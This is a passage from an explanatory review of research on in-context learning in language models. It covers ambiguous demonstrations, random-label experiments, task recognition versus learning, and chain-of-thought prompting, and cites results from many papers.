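Accidental ambiguity also occurs in practical work. In an appendix, Tamkin and colleagues asked text-davinci-002 to write commands that create storage "buckets" on Amazon's cloud service. Both demonstrations happened to have Japanese names and a server region in Japan. When the next request had a name from elsewhere, the model sometimes switched to another region, far more often for White American names than for Indian or Greek ones. After one extra demonstration showed that a name of the same origin didn't change the region, the model was nearly perfect on other names of that origin.

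### What decides when the examples don't

Under Bayes' rule, if the examples fit two tasks equally well, the prior decides between them. Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023) tested which task GPT-3 models follow in such cases in *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*. They wrote prompts with 16 demonstrations in which two features, such as sentiment and topic, predicted the label equally well. In one case, every review labelled 1 was a positive film review and every review labelled 0 was a negative restaurant review. They then tested the models on reviews where the features disagreed, such as positive restaurant reviews. Text-davinci-002 followed sentiment 92.4% of the time and topic 7.6%.

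These defaults depend on training. Two of the datasets involved comparing a pair of texts, for example to judge whether one sentence follows from another. On these, the base model davinci followed superficial features, such as shared words or length, in 62% to 68% of cases, while the instruction-tuned text-davinci-002 followed the task that the dataset was made for in 66% to 73%. An instruction-tuned model can therefore appear to infer the task from an unclear prompt when its default happens to match what the user wants.

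Si and colleagues also tried to override the defaults. When they changed half of the demonstrations so that topic predicted the label and sentiment didn't, text-davinci-002 classified by topic in 99.3% of cases. Telling it to classify by topic worked almost as well. For davinci, a base model, the same change to the examples raised the share of cases classified by topic from 44% to 99.7%. The instruction would have clarified the task for a competent reader, but it lowered davinci's share to 22%.

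Punctuation was much harder to establish as the rule. Text-davinci-002 followed sentiment in 99.1% of cases when the alternative was whether a review ended with an exclamation mark or a full stop. It still followed sentiment in 98.0% of cases when eight of the 16 demonstrations contradicted sentiment.

No reasonable prior preference for sentiment explains this. Suppose a reader assumes that one label in 20 is a mistake. Each contradiction then makes punctuation 19 times more likely relative to sentiment, so eight contradictions make it about 17 billion times more likely. The reader would stick with sentiment only if they had started out believing it was more likely than punctuation by an even larger factor. It seems more plausible that the model couldn't easily use punctuation as a rule, or hardly treated it as a possible one. When each demonstration included an explanation that stated the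 punctuation rule, the model followed the rule in about half of the cases.

### Newer models

Nobody seems to have published a rerun of AmbiBench on current models. The closest tests from 2025 and 2026 mostly use small models or ones that are no longer the best available. These tests suggest that informative examples still matter a great deal, but that models don't generally beat people at working out what examples have in common.

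*Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) describes a direct test of whether more informative examples improve accuracy. The tasks were to name the sport associated with a country or the person associated with a company. Prompts had two, four or eight examples, which were either ambiguous pairs or pairs that identified the task. Accuracy was consistently higher with the identifying pairs, and the gap generally grew with the number of examples. This fits the Bayesian account, in which ambiguous examples add little however many there are.

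*Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models* (Bazigaran and Sohn, 2025) found that people did better than models at a "number game", in which a player sees between one and four numbers and judges which others up to 100 belong to the same concept. People shown only the number 15 tended to accept nearby numbers and other multiples of five, while OpenAI's o1-mini mostly accepted only 15 itself. With four examples, o1-mini matched a Bayesian model about as closely as people did. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-3-8B generalised less well than o1-mini.

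This is probably because o1-mini made too little use of priors. In the Bayesian model, examples are more probable under a narrow concept that fits them than under a broad one. The numbers 2 and 8 are both even, but there are 50 even numbers up to 100 and only six powers of two from 2 to 64, so a random draw of 2 and 8 is about 69 times more likely from the powers of two. Without a prior to offset this advantage, the best explanation of a single 15 is a concept that contains only 15. Bazigaran and Sohn found that a version of their model with no prior matched o1-mini best and people worst.

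Models can also get stuck on a wrong guess. In *Do You Get the Hint?* (2025), seven language models played a board game in which players guess a concept from a series of hints. All seven did significantly worse than people. The models needed fewer guesses than people for the concepts that both found, but on harder ones they often kept pursuing a wrong idea where people revised theirs.

In *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) examined Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to see what happens when an example is misleading. They studied attention heads, the parts of a model that move information between words, and found some whose output describes the task in words such as "cities" or "opposite". On average, 73% of these heads were the same whether the prompt used instructions or examples. Adding examples tended to activate the heads more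 strongly, and artificially strengthening the heads corrected the model's answers to some of the prompts it had failed.

One prompt paired Siri with Apple and the Hwasong-6 missile with North Korea, and the model had to complete the pair for the Bluesmobile, a Dodge car from a film. The intended task was to name the producer, but the model answered "America". Prompts with the missile example activated the heads for the product's country more strongly, and those for its producer more weakly, than prompts without it.

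The missile example is ambiguous, but the prompt as a whole isn't, because Apple is not a country. A reader looking for one rule that fits both examples would answer "Dodge". The model seems to have added up the support for each task without using the first example to rule one out.

Examples like the missile are easy to include by accident. *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* (2026) describes English verbs that don't change in the past tense and Chinese characters that look the same in simplified and traditional script. In both cases, the correct output is identical to the input, so the example also fits the task of copying the input.

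An experiment on Gemma-2 2B, a small Google model, suggests that a model can avoid the mistake by letting the examples influence each other. *Contextualize-then-Aggregate* (2025) tested a stripped-down version of the model in which examples could influence the answer but not each other. It scored 93% on the ordinary past-tense task but 56% on prompts with ambiguous verbs, where most of its wrong answers were copies of the input.

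## What do models take from demonstrations?

A film review labelled "positive" suggests to a model that the next inputs will also be film reviews, that "positive" is a permitted answer, and that an answer should be a single word. It may also help the model tell favourable reviews from unfavourable ones. Any of these could explain why a model improves after seeing such examples, so its earlier failure may have come from missing information, such as which answers were permitted, or from an inability to tell the two kinds of review apart.

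Reynolds and McDonell (2021) argued in *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models* that the examples in a prompt mostly help GPT-3 locate a task it had already learned in training. They were disputing the usual reading of the title of OpenAI's 2020 GPT-3 paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, which is that the model learns the task from the examples.

Their main case was translation from French to English. Ten pairs of sentences can't teach anyone French, so a model that translates well after seeing ten pairs must already have known the vocabulary and grammar. If the examples only tell it to translate, another way of telling it should work about as well.

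They tested this on Curie, a mid-sized GPT-3 model, using BLEU, which scores a translation from 0 to 100 by its overlap with a reference translation. Their reproduction of OpenAI's zero-shot prompt scored 18.7, and adding ten examples in OpenAI's format raised the score to 27.9. A simpler prompt with no examples, containing only "French:", the sentence, and "English:", scored 33.3. Adding one example to this prompt lowered the score to 27.6, apparently because the model sometimes treated the example as the start of a story that the next sentence should continue. With ten examples the score was 33.4, about the same as with none.

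This is a small experiment, with one task and two models. On the smaller model, Babbage, the colon prompt scored 23.5, slightly below the 25.1 for ten examples in OpenAI's format. OpenAI had also published a score of 38.3 with 64 examples for what was probably the same size of model as Curie, which is higher than anything Reynolds and McDonell obtained. (They couldn't reproduce OpenAI's other scores either, so their setup may explain part of the gap.)

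Still, the increase from 18.7 to 33.3 without any examples shows that the first zero-shot score badly underestimated what Curie could do. It doesn't show that examples never teach a model anything new. GPT-3 had seen plenty of French in training, and a task that a model already knows is a poor test of whether examples can teach it.

### Demonstrations with random labels

If a model learns to classify reviews from demonstrations, it must learn from how each review is paired with its label. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) tested whether that pairing matters by replacing the correct labels with random ones.

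Min and colleagues tested six language models, ranging from 774 million parameters to GPT-3's 175 billion, and used each in two ways, which they counted as 12 models. The 26 datasets included sentiment, paraphrase, hate speech and multiple-choice questions, but they tested GPT-3 and one other large model on only six of them. Each prompt had 16 demonstrations. Some prompts used the correct labels, and others used labels drawn at random from the permitted ones, so a positive review might be labeled "negative".

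Replacing the correct labels in demonstrations with random ones lowered performance by only 0 to 5 percentage points. The average drop was 2.6 points on classification and 1.7 on multiple choice, and most models still performed much better with randomly labeled demonstrations than with none.

In a task with two answers, a random label is right half the time, so some demonstrations in this test still have correct labels. Min and colleagues also tested demonstrations with every label wrong. GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, kept 97% of its gain from demonstrations on multiple-choice tasks, but lost nearly 10 points on classification. MetaICL, a small model with extra training on tasks laid out as demonstrations, kept 92% of its gain on classification and all of it on multiple choice.

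On nine of the datasets, they changed other parts of the demonstrations. The changes cost more:

| Change to the demonstrations | What the model can still see | Typical cost in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random labels from the permitted set | Kind of input, permitted answers, layout | 0 to 5 |
| Sentences from an unrelated source as inputs | Permitted answers, layout | 3 to 16 |
| Random English words as labels | Kind of input, layout | 5 to 16 (direct), 0 to 2 (channel) |

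A language model can be used to classify text in two ways. The direct method, which is the usual one, measures how probable each label is given the text. The channel method measures how probable the text is given each label. A channel model never has to produce a label, which is presumably why its performance hardly drops when the examples don't show the permitted labels.

Layout also mattered. Listing inputs without labels, or labels without inputs, did about as badly as giving no demonstrations, or worse. But MetaICL, used directly, kept 95% of its classification gain when the demonstrations paired random sentences from elsewhere with random permitted labels. Such a prompt shows little more than the permitted answers and where an answer goes.

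These results make much more sense if demonstrations specify the task than if they teach it. Sixteen reviews with random labels contain no usable evidence about what makes a review positive. The models improved anyway, so they must have learned the link between enthusiastic words and the word "positive" during training. The demonstrations showed that the task was to apply this link, and which words to answer with.

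The models didn't use the demonstrations as a competent reader would, though. If every label in a two-answer task is wrong, the demonstrations perfectly fit one rule: give the opposite of the usual answer. A competent reader would notice this rule and follow it. A model that keeps giving the usual answers fails to use part of what the prompt specifies, much as text-davinci-002 kept answering by sentiment in Si and colleagues' punctuation test.

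Min and colleagues' results suggest that models don't learn new tasks from demonstrations, if learning means picking up the correspondence between inputs and labels in the prompt. They concluded that models do learn if the term also covers adapting to the kind of input, the permitted answers and the format. They also noted that demonstrations may not help with a task whose input-label correspondence the model hasn't already absorbed in training, which later work could test.

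### When correct labels matter

Results vary a good deal around these averages. On a dataset of financial phrases, for instance, random labels lowered GPT-J's score by nearly 14 points. Several of the direct models also barely beat guessing on many of the classification datasets, even with correct labels. A model that is close to guessing has little accuracy to lose when the labels are wrong, so a small drop is weak evidence that it ignores them.

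Yoo, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Ground-Truth Labels Matter*, looked at the datasets one by one. They varied the share of correct labels in the demonstrations and fitted a straight line for each of 17 classification datasets:

accuracy = β₀ + β₁ × (percentage of labels that are correct)

The slope β₁ measures how much a model depends on correct labels. In their own setup it averaged about 0.31, so each percentage point of wrong labels lowered accuracy by about 0.31 points. At that rate, making every label wrong would lower accuracy by 31 points. Random labels in a two-answer task, where half are wrong, would lower it by about 15 points, three times the top of the range that Min and colleagues reported.

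The slope varied from slightly below zero to 0.815. It was steepest on a hate-speech dataset, where GPT-J's accuracy differed by as much as 80 points between correct and entirely wrong labels. Where the slope was below 0.1, the models could hardly do the task even with correct labels. This confirms that wrong labels made little difference in some of the earlier results because the models couldn't do the tasks.

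The 80-point figure exaggerates the role of the pairing. Suppose nine posts in ten are harmless. If every label is reversed, nine demonstrations in ten will be labeled "hateful", and a model that follows the more common label will get most answers wrong. Yoo and colleagues raised this problem and repeated the test on unbalanced datasets, with equal numbers of each label in the demonstrations. The slope fell but still averaged 0.19 for the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX and 0.31 for GPT-J.

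Different methods explain part of the disagreement between the two groups. The channel method lowers the slope, as does a common correction for a model's bias towards particular label words. Yoo and colleagues also scored plain accuracy, while Min's group used a measure that gives each class equal weight. Neither set of choices is obviously wrong. Quoting either "labels barely matter" or "labels matter a lot" without naming the task and method would be a mistake.

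Yoo and colleagues offered a second measure, which relates more directly to what a gain from examples consists of:

label effect ratio = (accuracy with correct labels − accuracy with random labels) ÷ (accuracy with correct labels − zero-shot accuracy)

Suppose, with made-up figures, that a model scores 40% zero-shot, 70% with randomly labelled examples and 80% with correctly labelled ones. Correct labels then account for 10 of the 40 points gained, a ratio of 0.25. The model would gain the other three quarters even with random labels.

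They found that this ratio and the slope both fell when the prompt described the task in more detail, but accuracy did not fall. This is expected if the correct labels had partly been helping the model identify the task, since a more detailed description already provides some of that information.

### Recognising a task and learning one

Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023) proposed in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* that demonstrations work in two ways, and that earlier experiments had mixed them together. In task recognition, the model uses the kinds of inputs and labels in the prompt to identify a task it learned in training, then applies it. In task learning, it picks up a new correspondence between inputs and labels.

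They define recognition by what the model can do without. If a model only recognises the task, its answer depends on the inputs and on the labels, but not on which label goes with which input:

P(answer | question, paired examples) = P(answer | question, inputs, labels)

To separate recognition from learning, Pan and colleagues tested base models from three families on three versions of the same 16 classification datasets. The first version had ordinary prompts with correct labels, so the models could use both recognition and learning. The second had random labels, so they could use only recognition. The third had no task description and replaced each label with a number, letter or symbol that had no helpful meaning. Each class kept the same symbol throughout the prompt. A model can do well on this version only by learning from the examples which symbol goes with which class. Even "0" tends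 to suggest "negative", so Pan and colleagues reassigned the symbols for every test question.

With random labels, accuracy stayed roughly flat as models grew from 350 million to 175 billion parameters and as the number of examples rose. With eight examples, even the smallest GPT-3 model scored about 10 points above guessing. With abstract labels, small models did about equally badly however many examples they saw, while large ones improved steadily with more examples. Given more than 16 examples, the largest models did better with abstract labels than with random ones. With 16 examples and abstract labels, GPT-3's davinci and the 66-billion-parameter OPT roughly matched their scores with correct natural labels.

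This explains much of the dispute about labels. Most of Min's models had 13 billion parameters or fewer, and small models rely almost entirely on recognition, so wrong labels barely affect their performance. Larger models also use the pairing of inputs with labels, and the performance gap between correct and random labels widens with size. The prediction that demonstrations can't convey an unfamiliar correspondence doesn't hold for large models, at least for simple correspondences. The improvement was steeper for sentiment than for the harder task of judging whether one sentence follows from another.

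"Learning" may be too strong a word here. Suppose the examples label favourable reviews "A" and unfavourable ones "B". A large model can already distinguish the two. It only has to infer that the distinction matters here and that "A" means favourable. A competent reader of a thousand film reviews would have to infer the same things, and would also need correctly paired examples to do so. The examples in the abstract version therefore clarify the task, just as the labels X and Y do in AmbiBench.

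Pan and colleagues concede a similar point in their limitations section. They write that models may map the patterns they see back to concepts from training, and that this could count as an advanced form of recognition. The growth in performance with more examples doesn't settle the matter either, because extra examples would help a model whether it is ruling out rival tasks or learning a new one.

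If a model does worse when the labels in its examples are wrong, it is using the pairing of inputs and labels. It might be learning a distinction it couldn't draw before, or only learning which familiar distinction to draw. The drop is therefore weak evidence that the model lacked an ability.

### Wrong answers and unusable ones

The experiments so far mostly used base models and scored them by comparing the probabilities of the permitted labels, or by looking for a label at the start of the reply. Chat assistants write whole replies, which a program must parse. A reply can fail this check even when the answer in it is correct.

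Long, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Does In-Context Learning Really Learn?*, used this to split the gain from examples into three parts. They sorted the replies into three groups. A reply is outside the label space if it gives an answer the task doesn't allow, such as "neutral" when the only options are positive and negative. It is out of format if the answer is allowed but the wording isn't on the program's list, such as "no-entailment" when the program looks for "non-entailment". The remaining replies are usable, and only these can count as correct.

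They then compared each question's reply without examples and with them. For *N* questions:

- label space gain = (correct replies that were outside the label space before − previously correct replies that are now outside it) ÷ *N*
- format gain = (correct replies that were out of format before − previously correct replies that are now out of format) ÷ *N*
- discrimination gain = (usable replies that went from wrong to right − usable replies that went from right to wrong) ÷ *N*

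In a made-up case, a model classifies 100 reviews. Without examples, 75 of its replies are usable, and 60 of those are right. Another 15 fall outside the label space, and ten use an unrecognised wording. With examples, all 25 unusable replies become usable, and 11 of the 15 and eight of the ten are right. One reply that was right becomes "mixed", which is unusable. Among the 74 replies that were usable both times, five go from wrong to right and three from right to wrong.

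The label space gain is (11 − 1) ÷ 100, or 10 points. The format gain is 8 points, and the discrimination gain is (5 − 3) ÷ 100, or 2 points. Accuracy rose from 60% to 80%, but only 2 of those 20 points came from choosing better between the permitted answers.

Long and colleagues measured each part of the gain for four instruction-tuned models on nine classification datasets, using five randomly chosen examples per prompt. The models were ChatGPT and GPT-3.5 Instruct, both from 2023, a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, and the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, which was tested on only seven of the datasets. For ChatGPT, the average label space gain was 8.8 points, the format gain 5.3 and the discrimination gain 0.9. The discrimination gain was close to zero for the other models too, and slightly negative for Mistral.

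Examples can change many of a model's decisions even when the discrimination score is near zero. Among ChatGPT's usable replies, 13% went from wrong to right when it saw examples and 10% went from right to wrong, a small net improvement. On one hate-speech dataset, the examples lowered ChatGPT's discrimination by nearly 17 points.

This split also explains the finding about wrong labels. When Long and colleagues put an incorrect label on every demonstration, the share of ChatGPT's replies that became usable barely changed, at 18.3% compared with 18.7% for correct labels. Discrimination got worse, but it had contributed so little that the overall gain fell by only about a point, from 19.3 to 18.1. Mistral's gain fell more, from 8.9 points to 3.9.

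For ChatGPT, the three parts add up to 14.9 points, but they should equal the reported total gain of 19.3. The exact split is therefore doubtful, although the large shift from unusable to usable replies is clear from the raw counts.

Each category can also include effects that its name doesn't suggest. When a reply changes from "neutral" to "positive" and is right, the formula attributes the gain to the label space. But the model may have answered "neutral" because it couldn't decide, and then guessed "positive". In a two-answer task, half of such guesses would be right. Some of these changes could even reflect real improvements in judgement, because nobody knows which permitted answer the model would have picked before.

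### Telling the model the permitted answers

A more direct way to find out whether examples supply information is to supply the same information without them. Long and colleagues added a sentence to the instruction that spelled out the permitted labels. For tasks about whether one sentence follows from another, for example, it asked the model to choose between "entailment" and "non-entailment". They then compared accuracy with this detailed instruction, with five examples, and with both:

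| Model | Original instruction | Detailed instruction | Five examples | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 54.5% | 73.6% | 72.9% | 73.4% |
| GPT-3.5 Instruct | 58.9% | 73.8% | 73.3% | 74.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 64.0% | 73.0% | 73.3% | 76.1% |
| Llama 2 13B | 57.1% | 63.2% | 73.9% | 74.8% |

For the first three models, one sentence listing the permitted answers did about as well as five worked examples. Adding the examples to that sentence did not improve ChatGPT's performance, so the list already provided whatever the examples had contributed on average.

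The clearest case is TREC, a dataset in which the model sorts questions into six categories by the kind of answer they call for. The categories include "numeric value" and "description and abstract concept". Mistral scored 6% with the original instruction, when only 9% of its replies were usable. It scored 67% with the categories spelled out and 65% with five examples. No competent reader could have guessed the six names, so the 6% doesn't measure Mistral's ability to sort questions, nor does the later 67% show that it had been holding back.

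Llama 2 is the exception. The detailed instruction raised its share of usable replies only from 76% to 87%, while examples raised it to 97%. On TREC it scored 51% with the instruction, 57% with examples and 74% with both. Missing information can't explain why Llama 2 so often strayed from the written list, because a competent reader would have followed it. The model seems to have been worse at following a stated rule than at copying a pattern.

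Examples add less information when the instruction already provides it. Long and colleagues also tested tasks such as marking the names in a sentence, where the instruction hinted at the form of the reply but didn't list the categories. In these tasks, examples contributed little to format compared with the other two parts. In writing tasks, which have no fixed set of answers, models picked up the style of the examples. Rewriting the sample summaries in more formal language made the models' summaries match the reference summaries less well, although nobody had asked for a formal style.

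### Recognition and learning inside the model

In *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025) tied the two uses of demonstrations to particular attention heads, working mainly on Llama-3-8B. They scored each head in two ways, calling it a recognition head if its output pointed strongly towards the label words as a group, and a learning head if its output favoured the right label over the others. "Recognition" here means knowing which answers are possible, which is narrower than in Pan's work, where it covers the whole task.

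They gave the model eight examples per prompt and switched off the top 3% of heads of each kind. With the top recognition heads off, the model gave a permitted label only about 20% of the time, down from nearly 100%. With the top learning heads off, it still mostly gave permitted labels, but accuracy fell by about 30%. The recognition heads attended more to the labels in the demonstrations, while the learning heads attended mainly to the new question.

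This result is partly expected, because Yang, Cho and Inoue chose heads that push the model towards label words, and removing those heads should make label words rarer. Their next experiment is more informative. They recorded the recognition heads' output on prompts with examples, then added it to the model's internal state on prompts without any. Accuracy rose to about the level it reaches with examples. Doing the same with the learning heads helped much less. They conclude that poor zero-shot scores on these tasks come mainly from weak recognition of the permitted answers.

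The learning heads' output helped more when the task was to write a short film review with a given sentiment, which has no fixed answers. Almost any sentence is permitted in that task, so a model has little room to misjudge which answers are allowed. The conclusion about zero-shot failure therefore probably applies best to classification.

Tang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning*, looked for the effect of demonstrations on the same model's internal state. Their prompts gave examples of a factual relation and asked the model to apply it to something new. When they corrupted the prompts so that the examples no longer agreed on one relation, accuracy fell. The model's state at each step consists of 4,096 numbers. Copying a part of that state with about 70 dimensions from the intact prompt to the corrupted one restored 79% of the lost accuracy,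 while copying the rest restored none. When they copied in the part belonging to another relation, the model's answers shifted towards that relation.

For these tasks, the examples seem to select a relation, and the model's weights supply the fact. But examples can't supply a fact about a new item, so these tasks offered little opportunity for teaching. The experiment shows how compactly a model can represent which task it is doing, but leaves open what happens when the examples contain something the model doesn't know. Tang and colleagues also caution that the whole mechanism need not be so small.

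### A format rule that the prompt had already stated

The contrast between format and skill is particularly sharp in models that take in sound as well as text. *When Demonstrations Fail* (Piao, Liao and colleagues, 2026) tested six of these models on transcribing speech, recognising emotion, identifying a speaker's gender and answering general questions about audio. Each prompt also set a rule for the answer's format, such as using only capital letters.

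One example raised some models' compliance with the rule, from 67% to 98% for BLSP-Emo and from 60% to 99% for Phi-4-Multimodal. Their skill at the tasks themselves hardly changed, whether they saw one example or eight. Even examples with reasoning written by a stronger model made no consistent difference when the prompt already described the task.

In this part of the experiment, the instruction already stated the format rule, so the example did not supply missing information. A competent reader told to answer in capitals would do so without an example. BLSP-Emo's 67% must therefore come from difficulty following written rules or from a disposition not to follow them. Its near-perfect score after one example shows that it could produce the format, but does not explain why it hadn't.

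When Piao and colleagues removed the written rule and kept only the examples, every model complied less often than it had with both. Gemini 2.5 Flash, with its reasoning mode on, dropped from nearly 100% to 79%, averaged over one to eight examples. DeSTA2.5-Audio complied only 34% of the time with one example. Some of these failures may be due to ambiguity, because a model can't tell from a single answer in capitals whether the rule is about the capitals, the length or something else. Whether examples alone worked as well as the written rule alone depended on the model. BLSP-Emo kept to the format 88% of the time with several examples and no rule, compared with 67% with the rule and no examples. For Phi-4-Multimodal, the figures were 90% and 60%. DeSTA2.5-Audio and Gemini did clearly worse with examples alone, while the two Qwen models did about equally well either way.

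When the task description was removed as well, leaving only recordings and answers in the prompt, most models followed the answer format as well as before or better. But their accuracy with short answers fell, most of all in DeSTA2.5-Audio's transcriptions. The models could copy the form of the answers without working out how they related to the sound.

### What each kind of gain is evidence for

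A gain in label space or format supports the missing-information explanation when the original prompt left the permitted answers or the format open. On TREC, for example, a human reader would have failed in the same way as Mistral, and a plain list of the permitted answers removed most of the failure. If the prompt had already stated the rule, as it did for the audio models, the same kind of gain suggests inability or unwillingness instead.

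A gain in discrimination is harder to interpret, because examples can improve a model's choices without teaching it anything about the subject. One of the datasets that Long and colleagues used asks whether two medical questions mean the same thing. ChatGPT's accuracy on it rose from 37% to 79% with examples. About 25% of its replies had been unusable before, so at least 17 of those 42 points must have come from better choices between the two permitted answers. (The reported discrimination gain is only 9.5 points, which is another sign that the published split is unreliable.)

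The detailed instruction taught ChatGPT no medicine, yet it produced a sizeable gain in accuracy, to 80%, without any examples. ChatGPT could evidently compare medical questions well enough all along, so the examples need not have taught it a new skill. Perhaps it had been applying a stricter or looser standard of sameness than the dataset's, or perhaps the program had misread its wordier replies.

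Other examples improve discrimination by coming closer to supplying the answer. When Long and colleagues replaced the random examples with those most similar to each new question, discrimination improved for all four models, and Mistral's total gain over its zero-shot score rose from 8.9 to 15.4 points. But a similar example usually has the right label, and the models tended to follow it. When the researchers chose similar examples with the wrong label, ChatGPT did 17 points worse than with no examples. If a model improves by copying the label of a similar example, the improvement isn't evidence that it could already judge the question itself but wasn't doing so.

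## When is a gain from prompting more than a clearer request?

When a model copies its answer from a similar example, the prompt helps without clarifying what the user wants. Other prompts raise scores even though they contain no part of the answer and no new information about the task.

A baker makes 4 trays of 6 rolls and sells 15. How many are left? Anyone who can do the arithmetic knows what this question means. *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, Gu and colleagues, 2022) reports how text-davinci-002, an instruction-tuned GPT-3 model, did on problems of this kind. It solved 17.7% of MultiArith, a set of multi-step problems, and 78.7% when the researchers began its answer with "Let's think step by step". On the harder GSM8K set, the same phrase raised accuracy from 10.4% to 40.7%.

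Chain-of-thought prompting means getting a model to write out its working before it answers. Asking for the working doesn't clarify the task, since a competent reader would give the same answer without that request.

In the method's first stage, the model continues from "Let's think step by step", usually writing a few lines of working. In the second, the researchers add "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is" and take the first number that follows as the answer. In the ordinary zero-shot test, a similar request for the answer came straight after the question, so the model had to give a number immediately.

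Most of the difference probably comes from how much computation the model can do before it answers. A language model does roughly the same amount of computation for each piece of text it produces. If the next piece has to be the answer, the model must multiply 4 by 6 and subtract 15 in one go. If it writes "24 rolls" first, it can use that number and only has to subtract 15.

Ordinary demonstrations helped much less. Eight example questions with only their final answers raised accuracy on MultiArith to 33.8%, and two examples did just as well. When the answers to the same eight questions included the intermediate steps, accuracy reached 93.0%.

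### Does the phrase specify a kind of response?

Kojima and colleagues asked for a number in both tests and scored only the final number. "Let's think step by step" could be read as a clearer request, because it asks for a worked solution instead of a bare number and a competent reader would write more in response, but the extra writing did not count toward the score.

The objection would be stronger if the phrase had mainly helped the model put its answer in a usable form, as examples did for ChatGPT on classification tasks. This seems to be what happened on one of the datasets, StrategyQA, which consists of yes-or-no questions. Without the phrase, text-davinci-002 scored 12.7%, far worse than guessing, and with it the score rose to 54.8%. But when the researchers asked for the answer with a plain "The answer is", the model scored 54.3% without the phrase and 52.3% with it.

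On MultiArith, the plain wording made little difference. The model scored 22.7% without the phrase and 79.3% with it, so getting answers in a usable form can't explain the gain. Both effects appear in Coin Flip, a task that asks whether a coin is still heads up after four people have each flipped it or left it alone. The plain wording raised accuracy from 12.8% to 53.8%, and adding the phrase raised it to 87.8%.

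The model also did well on easier problems. On SingleEq and AddSub, whose problems don't require several steps, it scored 74.6% and 72.2% without the phrase, and 78.0% and 69.6% with it. If the prompt had been unclear about what kind of answer to give, the model should have failed these problems too.

Kojima and colleagues tried 16 phrases on MultiArith. Accuracy was 77.3% with "First,", which specifies almost nothing about the response, but only 45.7% with "The answer is after the proof", which describes the response more fully. Irrelevant remarks such as "It's a beautiful day" didn't help, even though they gave the model the same opportunity to write something before answering, so what the model wrote apparently had to be relevant to the problem.

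The prompt "Let's think step by step but reach an incorrect answer" scored 18.7%. This is weak evidence about whether asking for steps helps, because a reader who followed the whole instruction would get every problem wrong.

These results also don't show misalignment as the Codex paper defines it, which requires that a model can do what the user wants and can tell that the user wants it. Text-davinci-002 could presumably tell that the user wanted the right numbers, but it failed because it couldn't solve the problem in the space allowed. The original prompt demanded the number immediately, and nothing suggests that the model could have supplied it that way. The better prompt showed only that it could reach the number by writing out the steps.

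### Examples that help a model use a map

Extra written reasoning can't explain every gain of this kind. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (Lepori, Linzen and colleagues, 2026) introduces a task in which each cell of a hidden grid has a word. The prompt lists the words along a random walk between neighbouring cells. It then gives example pairs that match a word with, say, the word two cells away in a fixed direction, and the model has to complete a new pair.

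The open models tested, which had between 4 and 27 billion parameters, got about 40% right on a 4-by-4 grid and did poorly on most larger layouts. The models' internal states still reflected the grid, with neighbouring words having similar representations. When the prompt listed every word's coordinates, accuracy was much higher with the same kind of example pairs, and some models exceeded 75% on the 4-by-4 grid. The pairs must therefore have specified the rule reasonably well, but the models had trouble combining the rule with the layout they had picked up from the walk.

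A simpler test pointed to the same difficulty. The models could continue the walk with a valid next word when the walk was in their own half-written reply, but they did much worse when it was in the user's message, only a few formatting tokens earlier. Their internal representation of the grid was about equally good in both cases.

Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026) found in *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* that demonstrations help with this task. They used names of fruit, and each demonstration was a solved case with its own walk, example pairs and final answer. The fruit were in different cells each time, so the model couldn't copy an answer from an earlier case.

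The "zero-shot" prompt contained no solved cases, but it specified the task through three to ten example pairs, depending on the grid, without describing the rule in words. An instruction to "move two steps to the right" wouldn't have been enough, because the walk shows only which fruits are neighbours and would also fit a rotated or reflected grid.

Accuracy rose with demonstrations in nine models from seven families. GPT-6.1-Terra, a closed model, exceeded 80% with 32 demonstrations. The researchers told the closed models to reply with one fruit from a list and no explanation, and capped replies at 16 tokens, which left little room for written reasoning. These models saw the list of permitted answers even without demonstrations.

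#### The shuffled walk

On the 4-by-4 grid, however, the six example pairs use 12 of the 16 fruits and the question uses another, so the answer is always one of the remaining three. A model that guesses among those three will be right a third of the time without using the grid, and 32 solved cases give it many chances to learn this shortcut.

To test for the shortcut, Matsutani and colleagues shuffled the walk in the final question. This removes the information about which fruits are neighbours but leaves the fruits, the pairs and the demonstrations unchanged. A model that relies on the grid should then do much worse, while one that relies on elimination should do about as well as before.

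The three Qwen3 models, with 4 to 14 billion parameters, did nearly as well on shuffled walks, so most of their gain probably came from elimination. The closed models did clearly worse on them. Of the answers that named one of the three remaining fruits, more than a third were correct, and in the larger models this share rose considerably with more demonstrations. The researchers conclude that elimination accounts for a large part of the improvement but not all of it.

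The layout of the grid was equally easy to recover from the Qwen3 models' internal states regardless of the number of demonstrations. But compared with erasing unrelated information, erasing the layout did more damage to the right answer with 16 demonstrations than with none. The demonstrations seem to have made the models rely more on a map of the grid that they already had. This can explain only a small part of the Qwen3 models' gain, though, because their accuracy hardly fell when shuffling removed the map.

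It is debatable whether the demonstrations also clarified the task. A patient, competent reader could usually reconstruct the grid from the walk and work out the rule from the pairs, so the demonstrations wouldn't change their answer, though a short walk might leave part of the grid unclear. But a real person might not suspect that a list of fruit was a walk across a grid, and they would at least learn from the demonstrations that the list mattered. The arithmetic problems are a clearer example of a gain without clarification.

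The same doubt applies to the board game Othello, another task where demonstrations helped. The prompt gave a list of moves and asked for an "answer" without mentioning Othello or legal moves. Solved examples would clarify that request for almost anyone.

### When a good example makes a model worse

Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) found in *From Harm to Help* that relevant, well-explained demonstrations often worsen the performance of reasoning models, which developers train to write out long working without being prompted. This suggests that clarity is not all that matters. They tested five such models, with up to 32 billion parameters, on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, and GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions.

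The prompt for each question included the most similar problems from a collection of 114,000, with full solutions by DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model of the time. Accuracy fell in every model on both AIME and GPQA. On AIME, one demonstration lowered it by roughly 6% to 16%, and three lowered it by as much as 35%. On GPQA, three demonstrations lowered it by 4% to 8%.

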